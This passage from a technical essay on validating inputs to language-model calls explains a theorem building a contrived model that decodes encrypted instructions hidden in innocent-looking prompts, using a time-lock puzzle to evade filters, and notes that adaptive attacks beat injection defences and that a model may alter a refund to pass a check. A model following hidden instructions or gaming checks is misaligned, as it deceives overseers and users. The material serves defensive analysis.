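Their main theorem starts with any source of innocent prompts that is random enough to produce a great many different ones. It then constructs a model and a source of adversarial prompts for which the filter fails:

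1. A program that writes text uses random bits to choose the words. Someone who has the program can work backwards from the finished text to the bits.
2. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction so that it looks like random bits, and uses those bits to write an innocent-looking prompt.
3. The key to the encryption is the answer to a puzzle, and the attacker includes the puzzle in the same bits.
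4. The model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.

The puzzle is a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver squares a starting number t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, which is the product of two primes. If n = 77 and the starting number is 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The attacker, who knows that 77 = 7 × 11, can divide 1,024 by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16 directly. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large t, the attacker still has this shortcut, but everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, which the model has time to do but the filter doesn't.

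The theorem assumes that there is no faster way to solve the puzzle without the factors, which nobody has proved. Ball and colleagues also prove two versions that rely on more standard assumptions. The first applies when the attacker and the model share a secret key, and it assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second applies when the model has a published key, and it assumes only that public-key encryption exists. Both versions also cover filters slower than the model, as long as the filter's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size.

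The theorem shows that a model with this weakness exists, not that everyday filters fail on everyday attacks. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they build is contrived. An ordinary model doesn't decode a customer's word choices into a puzzle and solve it. The shop needs a filter for one particular model, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often that filter would miss an injection in plain English. The construction also needs room for the hidden message, and a reason code with six possible values carries less than three bits.

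Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a platform for programs that handle money, in which the attacker stole more than $60 million through a flaw that had once seemed theoretical. Their model would also be hard to expose by testing, because it behaves exactly like a normal one on almost all innocent prompts. So the result is a good reason to doubt claims that a filter is safe for every model, but the shop still has to measure its own filter's error rates.

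### Alarms for unusual requests

A screening classifier looks for known kinds of bad content. It would accept a harmless note in Finnish even if none of the tested requests were in Finnish, so the shop might add a detector that compares each request with the tested ones and flags those that differ too much.

The staff can control the false-alarm rate of such a detector almost exactly. Suppose they build the detector from other notes, score the 3,000 test notes for strangeness, and set the alarm to go off above the 30th highest score. A new note from D is equally likely to take any of the 3,001 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it sets off the alarm is 30/3,001, or about 1%. This holds for any D and any detector, even a poor one.

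The catch rate has no such guarantee, because it depends on which unusual notes arrive. The detector might catch nearly all the Finnish notes but none of the notes that use the telephone desk's abbreviations. If the detector flags nothing, the shop learns only about the kinds of unusual note it tends to catch.

Other detectors compare a model's internal activity on a new input with its activity on the training data. Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024) write in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* that one such measure, surprise adequacy, takes a lot of computation and doesn't indicate whether a particular prediction is right. They also discuss conformance constraints, which describe a "safety envelope" around the training data. Two models trained on the same data get the same envelope, even if they fail on different inputs.

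### Preconditions computed from the network

Ahmed and colleagues instead derive the condition from the model. Their system, DeepInfer, uses Edsger Dijkstra's notion of a weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition on the input that guarantees a given postcondition. If a command adds 1 to x and the postcondition is x ≤ 500, the weakest precondition is x ≤ 499.

Consider a network with a single unit that computes

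y = 1 / (1 + e^−(2x − 1))

and suppose the postcondition is y ≥ 0.95. Working backwards,

2x − 1 ≥ ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94

x ≥ 1.97

In a network with several layers, the condition on the last layer's input becomes the postcondition for the layer before it, and so on back to the data. If this worked for the refund call, the shop could put the resulting limits in its schema.

With more than one input feature, though, separate limits for each are usually only approximate. If the exact condition is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4, the limits x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≥ 2 wrongly exclude the pair (0, 5). DeepInfer solves for its limits by least squares, so they don't have the guarantee of a true weakest precondition. It uses them statistically, counting how often validation data break each feature's limit and taking the average count as a threshold. For a new case, it compares the number of features above and below that threshold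 and labels the network's prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain.

The postcondition also concerns the size of the output, which Ahmed and colleagues required to be at least 0.95. A network can output 0.99 and still be wrong, so experiments are needed to show whether the limits are related to correct predictions.

DeepInfer was tested on 29 small networks that make yes-or-no predictions from tables of 8 to 28 numerical features, such as medical measurements or details of bank customers. For the more accurate networks, it accepted an average of 98% of the correct predictions (a recall of 0.98). Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of accepted predictions that were correct, was 0.84. An earlier system, SelfChecker, had a recall of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.52, but it was designed for larger image networks and didn't run on some of the small networks.

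A check can achieve high recall by accepting nearly every prediction. One of the diabetes networks was right in 119 of 153 cases. DeepInfer accepted 118 of the correct predictions, but also 33 of the 34 wrong ones. Its F1 from these counts is 0.874, while accepting every prediction would have scored 0.875. Another table in the paper lists only 108 accepted predictions for this network instead of 151, so it is unclear how many wrong ones DeepInfer caught.

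Ahmed and colleagues' rules cover numerical features and fully connected layers, which multiply their input by a fixed table of weights. Language models also have attention layers, where the weight one token gives to another depends on the text, so there is no fixed table to work back through. Numerical limits on the input would also mean little, because "token number at least 5,000" doesn't describe a useful set of notes. Finally, the method needs a postcondition, and nobody can write "the decision the refund policy calls for" as a range of output values.

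Ahmed and colleagues believe the idea could extend to attention layers by extracting features from the text and then inferring preconditions for the classifier that uses them. Those preconditions would limit the extracted features, so the shop would still need to know which notes produce them. For language models, the closest working equivalent is probably a classifier on the model's internal activity, like Fomin's, which learns its condition from examples instead of deriving it.

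### Comparing batches

Data Validation, a tool for Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, checks data in batches. One function compares the data with a schema, another checks for skew (a difference between the training data and the data in use), and a third checks for drift from one period to the next. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) argues that errors in the input data can cancel out any gains from better algorithms. According to ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*, hundreds of product teams at Google used the system on more than 700 pipelines.

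For a field with fixed choices, TensorFlow measures drift by the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change in any choice's share:

d = max |U(c) − D(c)|

where c runs over the choices. If "damaged" rises from 40% of requests to 55% and no other reason code changes by more, d is 0.15. The tool gives a warning if d exceeds a threshold.

The shop with Portuguese customers could use a language detector to add a language field and monitor it. Portuguese notes went from 0.1% of requests to 30%, so d is 0.299. Google Cloud's *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function*, which documents a version of these checks for databases, gives a default threshold of 0.3, so the shop would get no warning even though its failure rate had risen from 0.04% to 12%. A threshold of 0.05 would catch the change, but it might also trigger a warning every Christmas, when more parcels arrive late. TensorFlow advises users to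 choose the threshold using domain knowledge and experiments.

Other distance measures have different weaknesses. *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods*, a guide from the monitoring tool NannyML, warns that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives false alarms and is insensitive to changes in the tails of a distribution, where rare, difficult requests may be. The chi-squared test's result depends on sample size, so a busy shop would get warnings about trivial changes.

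Testing one field at a time also misses errors in how the fields fit together. Suppose a bug attaches each customer's note to the previous customer's reason code. Each reason code and each kind of note is as common as before, so the distance between the old and new distributions is practically zero for every field. But many records now contradict themselves, for example by pairing the code "not_received" with a note saying the parcel came on Tuesday.

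A distance between whole distributions would be more useful, because it limits how much the failure rate can change. If f, the chance of failure on each record, stays the same, then

R_U − R_D = Σ [U(x) − D(x)] · f(x) ≤ ½ Σ |U(x) − D(x)|

The right-hand side is the total variation distance. If it is 0.02, the failure rate can rise by at most two percentage points. Unlike the density-ratio bound, this bound is still usable when U contains a few records that D could never produce. But the shop would have to estimate the distance from samples, and even in simple cases the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

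### When accepting a batch justifies an accuracy claim

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) avoids this problem by testing only for differences that could affect the classifier's accuracy. Suppose the right decision depended only on the amount, with "approve" up to some unknown limit and "refer" above it. In the labelled examples, the highest approved amount is 40 and the lowest referred amount is 45. The limit must lie between them, so the right decision is known for every amount except 41 to 44. If 1% of a new batch falls in that range, a classifier that puts the limit at 42 is wrong on at most 1% of the batch, however much the rest differs from the training data.

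In general, the algorithm receives labelled examples from D and unlabelled inputs from U, the distribution in use. It either rejects the batch or accepts it and returns a classifier. For a chosen error ε and failure probability δ, it has to meet two conditions:

- **Soundness:** with probability at least 1 − δ, if it accepts, the classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs from U.
- **Completeness:** if U equals D, it accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

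The second condition excludes the trivial algorithm that rejects everything. It still allows the algorithm to reject a harmless change.

One of Klivans and colleagues' theorems concerns halfspaces, which are classifiers that give one label if a weighted sum of the features exceeds a limit and the other label if it doesn't. The theorem assumes that D is a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions (d independent features, each following a bell curve) and that one halfspace gives the right label for every input, both in D and in U. There is then an algorithm that meets both conditions with δ = 0.01, using

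C · d^(C · log(1/ε))

labelled examples and the same number of unlabelled inputs, where C is a constant. Its running time grows at a similar rate. The theorem makes no assumption about how U distributes its inputs.

The proof has two cases. If the examples include both labels, the algorithm can locate the boundary very accurately and then check that few inputs in the batch fall in the region where the label is still uncertain, as with the amounts from 41 to 44. If all the examples have the same label, the algorithm can't locate the boundary, so it checks that certain averages in the batch, such as those of squares and products of features, match the averages under D. If they do, inputs with the other label must also be rare in the batch.

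The proof connects passing the test to a claim about accuracy, and a schema check has no such proof. Even for such simple classifiers, the formula gives about a million examples with 20 features, an error of 1% and C = 1. Klivans and colleagues show that for some other classes, a certified classifier takes far longer to learn than an ordinary one. For convex sets, the known learning algorithms take time that grows roughly like 2 to the power √d, but any algorithm that meets both conditions needs time exponential in d.

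The refund call satisfies none of the theorem's assumptions. Notes don't follow a Gaussian distribution, the model is not a halfspace, and the fraudsters' copied notes rule out a perfect classifier. Klivans and colleagues give a version that doesn't require a perfect classifier, but its error limit includes a multiple of λ, the smallest combined error on D and U that any classifier in the class achieves. They prove that some such term is unavoidable.

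*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) later gave efficient algorithms for richer models, namely neural networks with a fixed number of layers and suitably smooth units, again without assumptions about U. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) describes rapid progress, including algorithms that test their own assumptions about noise in the labels. But these learning algorithms train a new classifier along with the test, whereas the shop wants to know whether it can rely on a model that somebody else trained.

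If the shop's staff can label new requests, they could take a simpler approach and check the replies to 300 of this week's requests, drawn at random. If all 300 are right, the rule of three gives a failure rate below about 1% for this week's process, regardless of last year's. The theory matters most when the right answers for new inputs are expensive or arrive too late.

### Single calls and callers who adapt

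Even a sound batch test supports only a claim about an average. If the classifier is wrong on at most 1% of inputs from U, a batch of 4,000 can be expected to contain up to 40 mistakes, and the test doesn't identify them. A related framework, PQ learning, determines which individual inputs to trust the classifier on. It returns a classifier and a region in which to trust it. The classifier makes few mistakes inside the region, and few training examples fall outside it. Klivans and colleagues show that any PQ learner also yields a batch test of their kind, so the stronger guarantee is at least as hard to get. Researchers believe that PQ learning takes impractically long even for some very simple classes.

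The claim about future requests also assumes that they come from the same process as the batch. A fraudster can violate this assumption by sending ordinary requests while the shop collects its sample and different ones afterwards. Screening has a similar weakness, since a 5% miss rate measured on last month's injections doesn't apply to a note that someone has reworded until it passed. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve recent defences against injections and similar attacks by adapting their methods.

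The shop could hold each batch until it has passed the test, so that nobody can change the requests afterwards. In the example with the unknown limit, the 1% bound then holds even if an adversary wrote every request in the batch. But the adversary can still choose which requests fall within the 1%. Ten fraudulent requests in a batch of 4,000 change any category's share by at most a quarter of a percentage point, so the drift test gives no warning, and the shop could pay all ten without exceeding its error limit.

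## What deployed programs check before calling a model

Programmers could add most of the checks described so far to their own model calls. To learn which ones they do add, Weng and colleagues (October 2026) examined 496 places where 40 open-source agents call a model. The agents include research tools, personal assistants, financial analysis agents, and coding assistants such as Codex and Gemini CLI. Each has more than 5,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity.

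### Finding checks that are missing

Anyone can find a program's checks by reading its code, but a missing check leaves nothing to read. Weng and colleagues therefore needed a separate statement of what each call requires. They produced it with four AI agents that worked in isolation:

1. One agent read the code around a call and described the call's job, leaving out the existing checks.
2. Another saw only this description. It worked out how the call could fail and listed the conditions that would prevent each failure.
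3. Another saw only the code and listed the conditions that the program already imposes.
4. The last one compared the two lists.

The refund call, for example, might be described as deciding on a refund from a reason code, an amount and a customer's note. The agent that never saw the program's code might then require that the order exists. Each condition had to come with a concrete case that would go wrong without it, and was not allowed to reject legitimate inputs.

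A condition could apply before or after the call, as in a Hoare triple. Another group of conditions covered the prompt's instructions to the model. The agents listed 2,699 conditions that the calls require and 5,017 that the programs impose.

Three of the researchers reviewed every needed condition without seeing the code, and a sample of the conditions that the agents had extracted from the code. Two judged each item separately, and the third settled their disagreements.

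### Many checks, few complete contracts

82% of the calls had code checks both before and after them, but only 26 of 492 (5.3%) met every condition they needed. The second figure sounds worse than it is, because a call fails this standard if it misses a single condition. Overall, the programs fully met 37% of the conditions. If a call needs four conditions, which is typical, and meets each with a probability of 0.37, the chance that it meets all four is

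0.37⁴ ≈ 0.019

or about 2%. Even at 90% per condition, only about two thirds of such calls would meet all four. A gap also doesn't always mean that a check is missing. The programs partly covered 39% of the needed conditions, for instance by checking on some paths through the code but not others, and had nothing for 15%.

The study found a gap in 62% of the conditions that should hold before a program calls a model. It groups most of the existing checks before a call into five kinds.

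| Checked before the call | Conditions found | Programs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The settings allow the call | 355 | 34 | Gemini CLI runs its router only if enabled |
| There is something worth sending | 344 | 34 | Cline makes no request for an empty set of code changes |
| The input has the expected shape | 341 | 32 | UFO sends one system message and one user message |
| The model can use only certain tools | 207 | 32 | TradingAgents gives an analyst four tools |
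| The input isn't too long | 122 | 25 | OpenClaw cuts identifiers to 64 characters |

These checks are sensible, and a schema could express several of them. None of the five kinds checks whether an input resembles what the developers tested.

Programs in the study left 28% of their conditions on meaning to the prompt, which the model may not follow, compared with 13% of their conditions on form. Those percentages include conditions on the model's reply. Code enforces about 99% of the existing conditions that apply before the call. The main problem with inputs is that needed conditions are missing or incomplete. Weng and colleagues counted 330 such gaps, which they call unchecked call inputs, in 34 of the 40 programs.

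Some programs try to check what an input means. STORM, which researches a topic and writes an article on it, first asks a model whether the user's topic is appropriate. It tells the model to answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason, but the code tests only whether the reply starts with "No". The program accepts the topic after any other reply, including a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer, so it can let through a topic that the model correctly judged inappropriate.

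The input to one call is often the output of another. In the 40 programs, 227 pieces of text generated by a model go into another model's prompt, and STORM has chains of up to 12 such steps. A schema for the later call usually can't check this text any more thoroughly than it can check a customer's note.

### Seven exploitable gaps out of 330

Weng and colleagues counted a gap as exploitable if a bad reply, caused by an attacker or by the model's own mistake, could reach code that would act on it. Only 7 of the 330 unchecked inputs were exploitable, and adding the missing check would have stopped the attack for only 3 of those. Of the 253 gaps in checking the content of replies, 81 were exploitable.

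Across all kinds of gap, 83% of the 1,697 were also ruled out, for example because a later check caught the bad value or no code used it in a way that mattered for security. The remaining 290 were technically exploitable. In 114 of these, the missing condition was part of the attack. Those 114 gaps came from 60 underlying faults, 38 of which could be triggered in tests. Small code changes stopped the original attack in all 38 cases, while labelling untrusted text gave mixed results.

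A developer with a day to spend on security should therefore probably start by checking the replies, especially those that trigger an action. A bad input does harm mainly through the reply it causes, and one check on the reply can prevent harm from many different bad inputs. In the refund call, for example, the program replaces every unexpected reply with "refer".

However, the screening rules explain part of the low count. One rule removed 716 gaps because they arise before a reply exists, as a missing input check does almost by definition. That rule suits a search for attacks, since an attacker needs a bad reply to reach some code. Another rule removed 132 gaps whose only effect was a failed run or a lower-quality result.

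Suppose all 24,000 of the second shop's yearly mistakes on Portuguese notes are wrongful denials. The check on replies would accept them because "deny" is a permitted word. The security screen would exclude the missing language check because no attacker is involved, even though the shop would have thousands of angry customers. The finding that 7 of 330 gaps are exploitable is therefore very little evidence of how often such ordinary failures happen.

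Some missing checks really are cheap to live without. Suppose 1% of the first shop's 200,000 requests mention a second order, and the model mishandles 30% of these. That makes 600 mistakes a year, and if each costs £15, the total is £9,000. The shop could have another model look for such notes. If this model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others, staff have to review

0.9 × 2,000 + 0.02 × 198,000 = 5,760

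notes. At £2 each, the reviews cost £11,520 and prevent 540 mistakes worth £8,100, so the shop is better off without the check. If the model mishandled 60% of these notes, the check would prevent mistakes worth £16,200 and pay for itself. The shop can't tell which case it is in until somebody measures the failure rate.

The tests also show that some programs depend on the model not to produce harmful values. The researchers could not trigger 22 of the faults, 15 of them because the model or the service running it would not produce the harmful value. A different model might produce it even if the program's code stayed the same.

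### How far to trust the figures

The list of conditions a call "needs" is a reconstruction, and another team would have written a somewhat different one. The agents in this part of the study were kept apart so that none could copy another's list, but they all ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and could still have missed the same conditions.

The human review helps, although the reviewers judged and corrected lists that a model had already written. They didn't write their own lists from scratch for comparison. Their agreement on the needed conditions was 0.95 by Gwet's AC1, a measure that corrects for chance, but only 0.60 by the more familiar Cohen's kappa. The two differ this much when nearly every item gets the same verdict. If two reviewers each approve 95% of items at random, they agree on

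0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

of them, or about 90%, without reading anything. Kappa counts all of that as chance, and it can come out low even when reviewers nearly always agree, which is why Weng and colleagues preferred AC1. So the high figure is compatible with careful reviewers and accurate lists, but it is weaker evidence than 0.95 suggests.

Checks in the code could also have influenced how the first agent described a call. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for referring to the implementation, and excluding them changed the share of gaps by less than one percentage point.

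The choice of sample is harder to correct for. A popular open-source coding agent has many contributors and few fixed business rules, whereas a shop's refund program may have a database of them. The study also left out programs that only answer questions in text. Closed commercial systems could have more checks or fewer, and I know of no comparable count for them.

### What current tools let a developer state

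The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools and data. MCP's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, requires each tool to have an input schema and each server to validate the inputs. The model writes these inputs, and a program receives them. The model then reads the tool's result, for which a schema is optional. If the result has a schema, the program that receives it "should" validate the result but is not required to.

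One of the page's examples is a weather tool with a string field called `location`, described as "City name or zip code". The word "kettle" passes the schema check because it is a string, and the check doesn't enforce the description.

Since July 2026, schemas in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have been able to use the full JSON Schema vocabulary. A tool's schema can now, for example, give each currency its own limit. Before that, conditional rules often had to stay in descriptions or in the application's code, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent software. The MCP proposal for this change warns that older software may fail to validate schemas that use the added keywords.

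MCP also has prompts, which are templates that a server fills in with a user's values. These are closer to the refund call, but the specification types their arguments less strictly. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Prompts* (2026) gives an argument a name, a description and a required flag, but no type. The server pastes the argument's value after the words "Please review this Python code". The page recommends validating arguments before processing them, and a security note requires careful validation but gives no method.

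DSPy, a Python library, has developers declare a call's inputs and outputs in a "signature". It builds on Pydantic, another Python library, which checks data against classes with typed fields and lets programmers add their own checks. DSPy's *Signatures in depth* explains that a developer can put any Pydantic constraint on a field, and that DSPy adds the constraint to the prompt as text. For the refund call, the prompt would then include the maximum of 500, which the shop's template omits. But the guide describes validation only for the model's reply. A developer who wants to keep an amount of 640 away from the model should validate the record before passing it to DSPy.

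*Expanding your signature*, in DSPy's documentation, shows how much field names affect a model's output. When the fields in a call that should write a haiku from a location and a mood are renamed a, b and c, the model instead writes an ordinary sentence about a quiet library. DSPy can also rewrite a signature's instructions automatically to improve results, and the developer then needs to rerun any earlier tests.

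Leoveanu-Condrei's contract layer, which also uses Pydantic classes, gives developers the most room to state what an input should mean. After the type check, the layer runs preconditions that the programmer has written as ordinary functions. For the refund call, one might be:

```
function check_refund(record)
  order = find_order(record.order_id)
  if order is missing
    fail "There is no such order."
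  if order.refunded + record.amount > order.price
    fail "Refunds would exceed the price of the order."
```

The layer can also have a model correct invalid records, but this can defeat the purpose of such a check. A model told that the refund is too large may lower the amount until the record passes, even though that isn't what the customer asked for. MCP also recommends returning validation errors to the model so that it can try again, but it recommends showing the user a tool's inputs before the call.

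Leoveanu-Condrei proposes scoring a call by the share of runs in which every condition passes. To simplify the calculation, the method groups the conditions and multiplies the groups' pass rates as if they were independent. If two groups each pass 90% of the time, the product is 81%, but the true share could be anywhere from 80% to 90%. The paper reports no experiments. It also treats two agents as equivalent with respect to a contract if both satisfy it. If the contract requires only that the output be one of three words, a model that approves every refund is equivalent to one that denies every refund.

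| Interface | What a developer can state about the input | What happens to the statement |
|---|---|---|
| MCP tool arguments | A full JSON Schema | The server must check it |
| MCP tool results | An optional JSON Schema | The receiving program should check it |
| MCP prompt arguments | A name, a description and whether it is required | The server should check the arguments |
| DSPy input fields | Types and Pydantic constraints | The prompt mentions the constraints |
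| Leoveanu-Condrei's layer | Types and conditions written as code | The layer checks them, but the program can continue after a failure |

None of these interfaces has a standard field for recording the kinds of input on which a developer tested the call. The developer could list them in a description, but no validator would check inputs against it.

### The refund call's contract

The shop can still write down its whole contract next to the schema, including the conditions that no program checks. The version below assumes the shop has added the look-ups, screening classifier and web-form type described earlier.

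The schema and the program's types check that:

- the record has exactly the five fields, with a reason code and a currency from the lists;
- the amount is a whole number from 0 to 500 and within the limit for its currency;
- the order number has the right form;
- the note has at most 2,000 characters;
- the note came through the web form that the staff tested.

Other code checks that:

- the order exists, and all refunds on it, including this one, add up to no more than its price;
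- the carrier's log shows no delivery if the reason code is "not_received";
- the screening classifier gives the note a score of at most 0.5;
- a language detector identifies the note as English or German;
- the template, the settings and the model's version name are the same as in the tests.

The shop assumes, without checking each request, that:

- the customer is telling the truth;
- the note agrees with the reason code and concerns only one order;
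- the classifier and the language detector are right about this note;
- the note contains no instruction or false claim about the refund policy that changes the model's reply;
- the provider hasn't changed the model while keeping its version name;
- the staff would still judge the test requests as they did then;
- the call fails no more often on this year's requests than on last year's.
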